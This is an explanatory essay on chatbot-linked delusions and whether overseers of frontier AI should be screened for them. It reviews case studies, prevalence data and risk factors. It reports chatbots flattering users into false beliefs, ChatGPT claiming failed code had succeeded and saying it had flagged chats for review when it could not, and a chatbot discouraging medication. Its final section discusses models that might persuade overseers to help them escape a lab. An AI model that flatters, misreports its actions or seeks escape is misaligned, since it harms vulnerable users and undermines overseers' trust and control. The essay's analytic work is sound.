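# Should overseers of frontier AI models be screened for susceptibility to chatbot-induced delusion?

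## Chatbot-linked delusions and the people who oversee frontier models

A chatbot-linked delusion is a false belief that begins, worsens or acquires its content while someone is using an AI chatbot. The person keeps the belief no matter how strong the evidence against it. Newspapers usually call this "AI psychosis". The widely reported cases involve ordinary users who, over days or weeks of conversation, came to believe things such as that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Psychiatrists disagree about how much of this chatbots cause, and nobody has a good count of cases.

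The people who oversee frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, are heavy chatbot users who have received little attention. They test, study, monitor and approve models for AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and for the outside organisations that check those companies' work. They may talk to a model for much of the working day, sometimes alone, and sometimes using versions that lack the protections ordinary customers get. If long conversations with a chatbot can weaken a person's grasp of reality, their employers have a health risk to consider, and possibly a safety risk too, because overseers judge whether a model is fit to release.

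Employers could respond in three broad ways. They could screen staff and keep those at higher risk away from the work. They could instead limit everyone's exposure by capping hours or by rotating people on a schedule between heavy model contact and other work. Or they could offer confidential care and focus on making the models less likely to reinforce delusions.

### Delusion, psychosis and the spiral

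*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of delusions in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which is "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". An example, adapted from one by McGill University, is someone who is certain that a foreign intelligence agency controls ChatGPT in order to spy on them, and whom no explanation can persuade otherwise. Someone who only wonders whether the agency can read their chats has a worry rather than a delusion.

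Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who specialises in early psychosis, considers a belief delusional only when the person is completely convinced of it. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Girgis describes a clinical scale from 0 to 6, on which 1 or 2 is typical, 3 to 5 is a problem but not delusional, and 6 is fully delusional. Someone who is 99% sure still has some doubt, which a clinician can work with. By this standard, many people with very odd ideas about AI are not deluded.

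Psychosis is the wider state of losing touch with reality. Girgis lists four main kinds of symptom (delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech) and counts any one of them as psychotic. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a woman who had several of these symptoms at once. She arrived at hospital agitated and disorganised, with rapid speech and racing ideas, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. But Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, note that hallucinations and disordered thought appear in accounts far less often than delusions, so "delusion" is usually the more exact word. Moore and colleagues also prefer it, because it names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

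A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. One well-known case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues recount that Brooks asked ChatGPT for help with his son's school assignment and fell into a three-week spiral in which he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Such exchanges often start with something mundane. The user finds the chatbot helpful, confides more, and tries out an unusual idea. The chatbot agrees and elaborates, the user comes back more confident with a bigger version of the idea, and the chatbot agrees again.

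The usual explanation for that welcome is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In Girgis's example, a user claims to be the Messiah, and the chatbot replies that they are indeed extremely special and may well save the world. Olisaeloka and colleagues attribute sycophancy partly to training, in which developers tune models to satisfy the people who use and rate them. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages.

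### "AI psychosis" in the clinic and in the office

"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and even clinicians use the term for different things. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, describes four roles that a chatbot can play. It can be the catalyst that sets off symptoms in someone with no history of them, the amplifier of an existing illness, or the co-author of a developing story that ends in risky action. It can also be the object of a delusion, as when a person who is already developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous says that person's schizophrenia would probably go on developing without the chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" for a similar reason.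 He explains in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom of an episode. Moving a troubled overseer to other work might therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the chatbot's role in the illness.

In the technology industry, "AI psychosis" has come to cover much more than clinical illness. It can mean obsession. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of a "state of AI psychosis" over coding tools. It can also mean overconfidence, as when Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, applied it to fellow chief executives who see only what AI does well. Futurism, commenting on Levie's remark, rightly saw a major difference between an executive who believes AI hype and one who believes that a vast conspiracy is after them. Because the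 term is used so loosely, a survey that asked lab staff whether they knew a colleague with "AI psychosis" would count people who are sleepless or overexcited together with people who are ill.

### What overseers do, and how they meet the models

Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly. They may coax it over a long conversation, play a role, or keep pressing it on whatever subject makes it misbehave.

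Evaluators run planned tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and other models now conduct much of the conversation in these tests. For example, an evaluator can run SpiralBench, a test for the kind of exchange that draws people into delusion, without talking to the model being tested. As *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes in detail, one model plays the user for 20 turns from each of 30 opening prompts, and another grades the replies on nine criteria, including pushback, escalation and delusion reinforcement.

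Other staff read transcripts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages, and a worker who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. Other employees shape a model's character. At Anthropic, according to Lawfare, Amanda Askell leads the personality alignment team and is the primary author of a document of more than 20,000 words on the values and character of Claude, the company's model. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that Anthropic researchers also put Claude through psychology experiments and a kind of therapy.

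People who approve releases can work mostly from what others have written. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a digest of Anthropic's published material, describes a process in which subject experts document their findings and colleagues give feedback before the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

The companies do not appear to publish figures on how many hours any of these people spend with models. Job titles are a poor guide, because an approver who has never red-teamed a model may still use a chatbot all day for other work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that many people at the company connect their own ChatGPT to Slack, the office messaging service (reposted in Willison, 2026).

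The kind of contact is probably more informative. Torous names three features that are common in public reports of harm: conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice instead of text. A character researcher who spends weeks in open-ended talk with a model about its inner life fits that description fairly closely, while someone who reads logs does not. The logs may be distressing or even persuasive, but an old transcript can't reply to readers or agree with their ideas.

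People who direct agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing software, can work extreme hours, but their exchanges with the models are mostly about code, and their common complaint is exhaustion. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios that after he switched to this way of working, he went months without proper sleep until a doctor prescribed medication. Olisaeloka and colleagues include sleep deprivation among the conditions that contribute to delusions, though it is not itself a delusion.

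Solitude is harder to see from outside. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a first-person account, describes a spiral that grew out of talking with ChatGPT for one to two hours a day about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The writer mentioned the project to friends but held back the details, wanting to perfect the ideas first. Many overseers work on alignment as their job. An overseer who works on an unreleased model may also have no choice about keeping quiet, if confidentiality rules forbid any mention of it at home.

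The clearest difference is in safeguards. Some of a public chatbot's protections come from training, and others come from the system prompt, the instructions an app gives the model before the user types anything. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it found that their replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It largely addressed this by updating the system prompt of its public app, so a tester who uses the model without that prompt doesn't benefit from the fix.

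Testers also use "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without the usual refusals, because they learn little about whether a model can do a harmful task if it refuses to try. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, which the finished model refused to do. Removing refusals may not make a model more flattering, but a lab could check by running both versions through a test like SpiralBench.

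### Illness and bad judgement

An employer might fear that the work will make an overseer ill, or that it will distort the overseer's judgement. A healthy overseer could still come to trust a model too much, or see intentions in it that are not there, and so assess it wrongly. Public discussion tends to confuse illness with bad judgement, but either can easily occur without the other.

The clearest argument for separating bad judgement from psychiatric vulnerability comes from a mathematical model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. This user has no illness and makes no errors of reasoning, yet can still spiral into a confident false belief if the chatbot is sycophantic. Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts does not solve the problem, because it can still mislead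 by selecting true statements that suit the user. In one set of simulations, catastrophic spirals became more frequent as the sycophancy setting rose from zero, and were significantly more common than with an always-impartial chatbot once it reached 0.2. The paper concludes that telling users about sycophancy may make spirals rarer but will probably not end them, which weakens the case that overseers are safe because they know how models work. Real people under deadline may do better or worse than the simulated users, but the simulations show that bad judgement can begin without psychiatric vulnerability.

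A dangerous model can reach the public, or stay in use, if the people responsible for catching its faults come to trust it more than the evidence warrants.

Even the labs don't know whether a model could bring that about by persuasion. Anthropic found that a helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. It called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached the limit of what it could measure and the targets were simulated people.

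An overseer's illness may not affect oversight. A log reader who falls ill needs help, whether or not they have any say over a release. An organisation can also misjudge a model when its testers are healthy and have judged it correctly. Before OpenAI released a notably sycophantic version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, some of its expert testers had said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good, and the company released it. Willison (2025), who quotes OpenAI's own account, thought the biggest mistake of the episode was that the company trusted these results over its testers' judgement.

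Illness and bad judgement need different remedies. The tools of occupational health, such as sensible hours, early and confidential help, and treatment, are suited to illness. For bad judgement, an organisation needs the precautions it would take against any expert's error: a second reviewer who has not spent weeks with the model, conclusions that someone else can check against the transcripts, and a release decision by people other than those who know the model best. A psychiatric screen would do little to prevent bad judgement, since a healthy enthusiast would pass it. Confidential care would not do much either, because the people who rely on the overseer's verdict would not be told of a problem. Exposure limits are most likely to help with both, though a cap on hours does not correct a mistaken report that is already on file.

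### Screening, monitoring, supervision and surveillance

"Checking on staff" can mean several things, and they differ in who learns what about whom.

Screening means testing people without known illness, before or during a job, to find those at higher risk. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that suggests what such a test might contain. It asks, among other things, whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they would rather spend time with it than with family or friends, and how often they believe AI over a human expert. The questionnaire is modeled on the forms patients fill in at a doctor's office, which is a different setting from screening by an employer.

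In clinical monitoring, a health professional repeatedly checks people already in the job. The clinician can keep the findings private and tell the employer only whether the person is fit to work. Supervision of work needs no medical information, because a manager or colleague checks whether the evidence supports the overseer's reports.

Surveillance of chats means reading an employee's conversations with a model to assess the employee. The same transcript can be used for supervision or surveillance, depending on why it is read. OpenAI uses AI judges to review millions of conversations for faults in the model's behaviour. Building a similar system to assess the person typing would take little new technology, but monitoring a workforce this way would be very different from checking a model.

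Companies have been slow to look for distress even among customers. While ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who studied the Brooks case, told Fortune (2025) that people hope humans are watching the system and catching the worst cases, but that those safety nets seemed to have failed here.

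As of December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have said publicly that it does any of these things to protect its own staff, or their judgement, from chatbot-linked delusion. Labs do have their work checked, and Anthropic includes findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, but those checks assess the model rather than the staff. A company could be running a health programme without announcing it, so the lack of public statements is weak evidence about what labs do internally. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to screen overseers for this condition either, so the case for screening has to rely on examples from jobs where employers already screen for other things.

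## What the documented cases show about causes and risk factors

Whether an employer should test its overseers, limit their hours or simply offer them help depends on what starts a delusional spiral and who is likely to fall into one. Most of the evidence is chat logs and clinical case reports. The few attempts to count cases give widely different results, mostly because they count different things.

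### How one spiral unfolded

Allan Brooks's delusional spiral is the best documented because he gave journalists his entire ChatGPT history. Brooks, then 47, was a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he spent roughly 300 hours with the chatbot, writing 90,000 words and getting more than a million back, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation.

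A children's video about pi led Brooks to ask ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that reply as the point where ChatGPT shifted from plain, accurate answers to flattery. In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) counts only 36 messages between the first question about pi and ChatGPT telling Brooks he had "pierced the veil". OpenAI had withdrawn its notoriously sycophantic update about a week earlier, so Brooks was using a version that the company considered more balanced.

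Brooks had doubts from the first night, when he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional and it said no. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education. He later asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance each time. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors because a model uses the conversation so far to work out what should come next, and advice to get some sleep doesn't fit a story about a world-changing discovery. OpenAI had also recently given ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats, so even a new conversation carried over context from the old ones.

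Brooks wanted proof, and at this point it became hard for him to reason his way out of the spiral. ChatGPT wrote real programs meant to break standard encryption with his new mathematics, and when they made little headway, it reported success anyway. Brooks could not read the code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who examined the ideas for the newspaper, saw technical terms blurred with their everyday meanings, which Brooks also had no way to notice.

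After this false success, Brooks believed that he could break encryption, that banks and governments were therefore in danger, and that he had to warn them. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, using documents that ChatGPT had drafted. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT wrote that the silence showed how serious the findings were, and two days later that a security agency was probably watching him. Brooks began to peer through the curtains before he went out. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on the chatbot, eating little, sleeping badly and smoking more cannabis than usual.

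Several of Brooks's friends were enthusiastic, and his best friend of 20 years came to believe in the discovery too. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which wrote him a long message that included a section on why he was not having delusions of grandeur. He also asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, but his question was leading, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory held up. On 24 May he gave Gemini a neutral hypothetical instead, and it put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT said that none of it was true.

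The newspaper later gave two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, excerpts from the middle of the conversation and asked them to continue it. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had earlier ended the user's delusion because it received the whole story in the first message. A second reviewer seeing an overseer's findings for the first time would have the same advantage.

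Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then studied the transcript with Brooks's permission. He ran classifiers, automated tools that label each message for a particular quality, on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They marked 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that Brooks was special. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, OpenAI had developed the classifiers with MIT and made them public. OpenAI could therefore have spotted the pattern with its own tools. The percentages don't show that the agreement caused Brooks's belief, since Adler had no ordinary conversation of similar length for comparison.

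Adler also examined what happened when Brooks, by then furious, demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the chatbot was so adamant that he wondered whether he was mistaken and wrote to the company to ask. His expertise as a safety researcher did not stop him from doubting what he knew, but because of it he knew whom to ask, and he believed the answer.

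Experts disagree on whether Brooks was clinically delusional. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist, who first saw him in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. On Girgis's scale, where only complete conviction counts as delusion, Brooks would probably fall short, because he kept asking whether what he believed was real and gave it up the day he got a straight answer. By then he had still nearly wrecked his working life, so anyone counting cases has to decide whether to include people like him.

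### Chatbots and an illness already under way

The patients who reach psychiatrists often have a more obvious explanation for their symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to a London emergency department about a week after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party. He had slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI.

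He had been talking to ChatGPT throughout, and gave his doctors the transcript. When he asked whether he had completed life, it replied, "you've completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, its answer included "You're not lost in delusion". Probably after he had reached hospital, he asked it what mania was. ChatGPT told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and that his willingness to check in was a strength. His doctors had noted that he had limited insight, but this reply gave him a reason to think otherwise. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic they had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice.

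But elsewhere in the transcript, ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. He never asked it to be supportive in this transcript, although he may have done so in another chat that the doctors didn't see.

The hospital detained him under mental health law. Staff gave him olanzapine and sleeping tablets and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had weakened. He later stopped the olanzapine during a voluntary stay at a private hospital and continued to recover. Because his drug use, sleeplessness and chatbot use all stopped at roughly the same time, it's impossible to tell from his recovery which mattered most. Shah and Morrin think his drug use is the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

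The chatbot's effect on his treatment is easier to establish, and similar effects appear in other cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah only after his diagnosis. It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot, and his conviction weakened over about three months. Joe Alary, another Toronto-area man whom Milton interviewed, refused his mood stabilisers after a chatbot validated his doubts about them. An overseer who fell ill for reasons unconnected with work could likewise become harder to treat by continuing to talk to a model.

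### What recurs across chat logs

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns across many spirals. They collected logs from 19 people, 391,562 messages in all, through a public survey, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks now works for. They wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a suicidal thought from the user or a claim by the chatbot to have feelings. A Gemini model applied the codes to every message. It agreed with human raters 78% of the time on a test sample of 560 messages, but the agreement was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

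Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and ascribed some grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories like Brooks's, and about half involved discussions of AI sentience. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. (The paper is inconsistent on how many of the 19 users expressed such interest. It gives all of them in one place and 15 in another.)

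After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was also longer, on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These figures account for how far into the conversation each message came, but they don't show whether the messages caused the longer conversations. Declarations of love may keep people typing, but people already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

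How the logs were collected limits what they can prove. Everyone in the sample had reported harm or had relatives who did, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The study therefore can't show how often such conversations end in harm, because nobody knows how many users have similar ones and are unharmed. It also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter contented users just as often as they flattered these 19, flattery is a poor explanation for why these people were harmed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes also apply to conversations without delusion. They had no diagnoses, and only four participants gave their age and sex, so the logs reveal little about who was vulnerable beforehand. People still in a delusional spiral also seldom volunteer for a study of harm, because they don't think they have been harmed.

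### How often it happens

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because patients do not have to recognise the harm themselves. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, and Zachary Bergson and colleagues there searched the centre's records for terms such as "ChatGPT". The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes the method. The final study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises it. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, 28 (0.013%, or about one in 7,700) had a psychosis linked to chatbot use.

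Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it. Among the chatbot users, 61% (17 people) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% (8 people) in this second group. The study was small, and age might account for part of the gap, because first episodes usually come in early adulthood and young adults also use chatbots a lot. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests a more direct explanation: the onset of psychosis is confusing, people want to understand what is happening to them, and they can always get an answer from a chatbot.

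The Vanderbilt team also rated the chatbot's role in each case, using a system not yet clinically validated. In 64% of cases the chatbot was an amplifier that worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the object of the delusion. It was rarely a catalyst that set off new symptoms. This fits with the high share of first episodes, since a first episode can begin weeks before the chatbot becomes involved.

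Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's well-documented sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the months after the release make up more than half of the study period, and about 16 cases would have fallen there if they were spread evenly. Many more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had become more likely to ask about chatbot use.

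Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Futurism reports that they found 181 clinical notes mentioning chatbots and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The possible harm was mostly worsened delusions, but Aarhus University's *New research* also lists possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the group, told NR Times in *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because records contain only what staff write down. He attributes part of the recent rise in notes mentioning chatbots to staff becoming more aware of them.

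OpenAI, which can observe far more people than any hospital, estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin translate this into 560,000 people. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recounts that Adler has urged caution with such disclosures because companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. Even if the figure is exact, it includes everyone who shows these signs while using ChatGPT, including people who were ill before they started using it.

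Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, asked 4,156 readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and reported the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He assumed that each reader had about 150 family members, colleagues and close friends, so the 77 reported cases came from a pool of 623,400 people. That is about one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year. As a check, he asked the same readers about identical twins and people named Michael, and the method came close to the known rates for both. Psychosis is harder to recognise than a twin or someone's name, though, and if readers keep track of only 75 people, the true rate is double.

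| Estimate | Cases counted | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 people in mental health care | 28 (0.013%) over about 40 months |
| Danish records | Possible harm of any kind from chatbot use | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 38 (0.07%) |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Weekly ChatGPT users | 0.07% in a given week |
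| Alexander's survey | Signs of "AI psychosis" that a friend or relative noticed | An assumed 623,400 acquaintances | About 1 in 10,000 a year |

The Danish and OpenAI percentages match by coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of patients in treatment who were harmed, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who had symptoms. OpenAI's figure is also weekly and can't be converted to an annual rate, which could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to over 3.5%, if they are different people each week. The Danish rate is about five times Vanderbilt's, but the Danish researchers included several kinds of harm besides psychosis. Counts without a denominator, such as the more than 200 members of Brooks's support group, show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

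The low hospital numbers may explain why psychiatrists' impressions differ. John Torous told Harvard Gazette that the wave of such patients he had expected in his clinic never came. Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, so a psychiatrist at a single clinic could easily see none. At Alexander's rate, a lab with 5,000 staff could expect only one case every two years, assuming its staff are no more vulnerable than his readers' acquaintances.

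### Suspected risk factors

*You're Not Crazy* gives the fullest list of suspected risk factors. They include undiagnosed psychotic or mood disorders, a family history of psychosis, lack of sleep, recent stress or trauma, and drugs, including cannabis, caffeine and prescription stimulants. The paper also lists habits of mind, such as belief in the paranormal and a tendency to be impressed by statements that sound profound but are empty. It adds two warning signs in how people use chatbots. One is immersion, in which the chatbot crowds out human company, and the other is deification, in which the user treats the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god.

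Early psychosis is the only one of these risk factors supported by a direct comparison, from Vanderbilt. The evidence for existing psychotic and mood disorders is indirect but fairly persuasive. Readers described 60 relevant cases to Alexander in enough detail for him to classify. In 19, the person already had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another psychotic illness, a far larger share than one would expect among 60 ordinary acquaintances. Another 19 had some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. The Danish researchers found the harm especially among patients prone to delusions or mania, and Østergaard thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. Some of these people would have become unwell even without a chatbot.

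The documented cases provide less evidence for family history as a risk factor. It is a known risk factor for psychosis in general, but the patient in London had no known family history of mental illness, and none of the case counts include how often relatives were affected.

Sleep loss appears in many of the cases, including those of Brooks, the London patient and the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother. Shah and Morrin note that lack of sleep, drug use and stress are each associated with manic and psychotic symptoms in their own right. But sleeplessness is also a symptom of mania. Astral Codex Ten describes how the two can worsen each other: an exciting belief keeps someone awake, tiredness impairs their thinking, and the belief grows stronger. A case report that records a week of poor sleep can't establish which came first.

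The evidence on drugs has a similar weakness. Cocaine, prescription stimulants and cannabis all appear in the reports, and *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes another case that coincided with substance-induced psychosis. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part in his case, since he had smoked it for decades without trouble. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many heavy chatbot users take the same drugs and stay well, and nobody has published that figure.

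Isolation could plausibly raise the risk. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) cites research that isolation sustains psychotic beliefs by cutting people off from more ordinary explanations, and that loneliness predicts who starts talking to chatbots. The 19-year-old with Noah fits this well. Brooks doesn't, at least at the start, when he had three sons, a job and a group of friends who were following the discovery with him. He mainly lacked someone who would contradict him and whom he trusted more than the chatbot. Pairing overseers would not necessarily provide such a person, because a colleague can come to share the enthusiasm.

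Almost every detailed account describes immersion, and the Danish researchers also singled out intensive, prolonged use. But heavy use could be a result of the delusion, since people who believe they have made a world-changing discovery with a chatbot will naturally spend all day with it. It would help to compare heavy users who become deluded with equally heavy users who don't, but no such comparison appears to exist.

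Deification is the hardest of the proposed risk factors to assess. *You're Not Crazy* supports it with experiments in which people overestimated how accurate chatbots are, and with a finding that people who know less about AI are more inclined to see it as magical. Those studies measured trust in AI and interest in using it, not delusions. All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study treated the chatbot as sentient, but for many of them that belief was the delusion, or part of it. Calling the belief a risk factor is circular unless the person held it before the spiral began.

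### Cause or amplifier

Clinicians mostly lean towards the view that chatbots amplify a psychosis that was already present or developing, rather than cause one in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. *You're Not Crazy* points out that when news reports describe a victim with no history of mental illness, a careful clinical interview might have found one. Delusions also incorporate the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on a patient who believed that invisible wires connected an "influencing machine" to her bed. Someone who today believes that ChatGPT is controlling them might have had the same illness a century ago, with a delusion about a different machine.

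This comparison is flawed because machines of that kind never replied. A chatbot responds to the particular belief, adds detail to it and answers objections. Brooks began with a passing remark about dimensions rather than a theory, and ChatGPT supplied much of the mathematics, the faked tests and the claims of surveillance. He also recovered without antipsychotic medication, once he had proof that the story was false.

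Alexander compares such cases to folie à deux, a rare condition in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone who lives with them and sees few other people. The second person usually recovers once separated from the first. Alexander thinks the second person comes to believe the delusion in a fairly normal way, much as people come to believe rumours. The analogy is loose, because a chatbot can't be ill and the user and chatbot both contribute to the idea, but it explains how someone could hold an extravagant false belief for three weeks without having a psychiatric illness.

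But it is easy to overestimate a chatbot's role. Alexander has a relative, a retired businessman with no sign of mental illness, who is using chatbots to help develop an alternative to the theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. He had the idea years earlier, and the chatbots only made it easier to research and write up, but a stranger would assume it came from them. Many people in news stories may have had a similar private theory that nobody asked about.

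Two reviews from 2026 consider the question of cause open. Tong and colleagues list four things that a reported case might be: a psychotic illness that takes its subject matter from AI, a psychosis triggered by AI-related stress in a vulnerable person, a strongly held idea that never amounted to psychosis, or a mood disorder with AI as its theme. They conclude that existing reports are not a reliable basis for telling these apart. *The Parallel Consultation* is more cautious, concluding that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse.

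That last position seems too strict for cases in which a chatbot talked a patient out of medication, but it is right about the studies as a whole. The answer also depends on what the chatbot is supposed to have caused. There is little evidence that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic. Vanderbilt found few cases in which the chatbot was the catalyst, and only six of Alexander's 60 people had become fully psychotic with no earlier risk factor that the reader mentioned, from which he estimates a rate of about one such case per 100,000 people a year. There is better evidence that a chatbot can lead someone with no diagnosed illness into a false and damaging belief. Brooks is the clearest example, and another 16 of Alexander's 60 had become cranks, but not psychotic, with no known risk factors.

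To separate cause from amplification properly, researchers would have to recruit a large group of chatbot users while they are well, record their sleep, drug use and psychiatric history, and follow them long enough to see who becomes ill. Tong and colleagues call for such long-term studies, but so far researchers have mostly worked backwards from people who had already come to harm.

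## The case for screening and certifying overseers

The best argument for screening overseers depends on how much damage one person could do while deluded, not on how common chatbot-linked delusions are. No version of this argument has been published, so an advocate would have to build it from the rules for nuclear weapons workers and from proposals to vet AI lab staff for other reasons.

Most overseers could do little harm alone. If someone who reads chat logs became convinced that a model was conscious, they might need help, but they couldn't move the model. A few people can copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), switch off its safeguards, or give a verdict that nobody checks before a release. If someone with access to the weights believed that an unreleased model was sentient, as the users in Moore and colleagues' study believed of their chatbots, they might decide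 to free it, and they might succeed. They could do more harm than Allan Brooks, who thought he had to warn governments but could do little more than write to them.

A model might encourage an overseer who is prone to chatbot-induced delusion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) already classifies models that may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of a lab as a distinct kind of insider threat. An overseer who trusted such a model could help it escape from the lab.

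On this argument, offering confidential help is not enough, because people in a delusional spiral often can't tell that they need it. Brooks had doubts, but he raised them with ChatGPT. A compulsory check would also reach people who feel well and so wouldn't go to a clinic.

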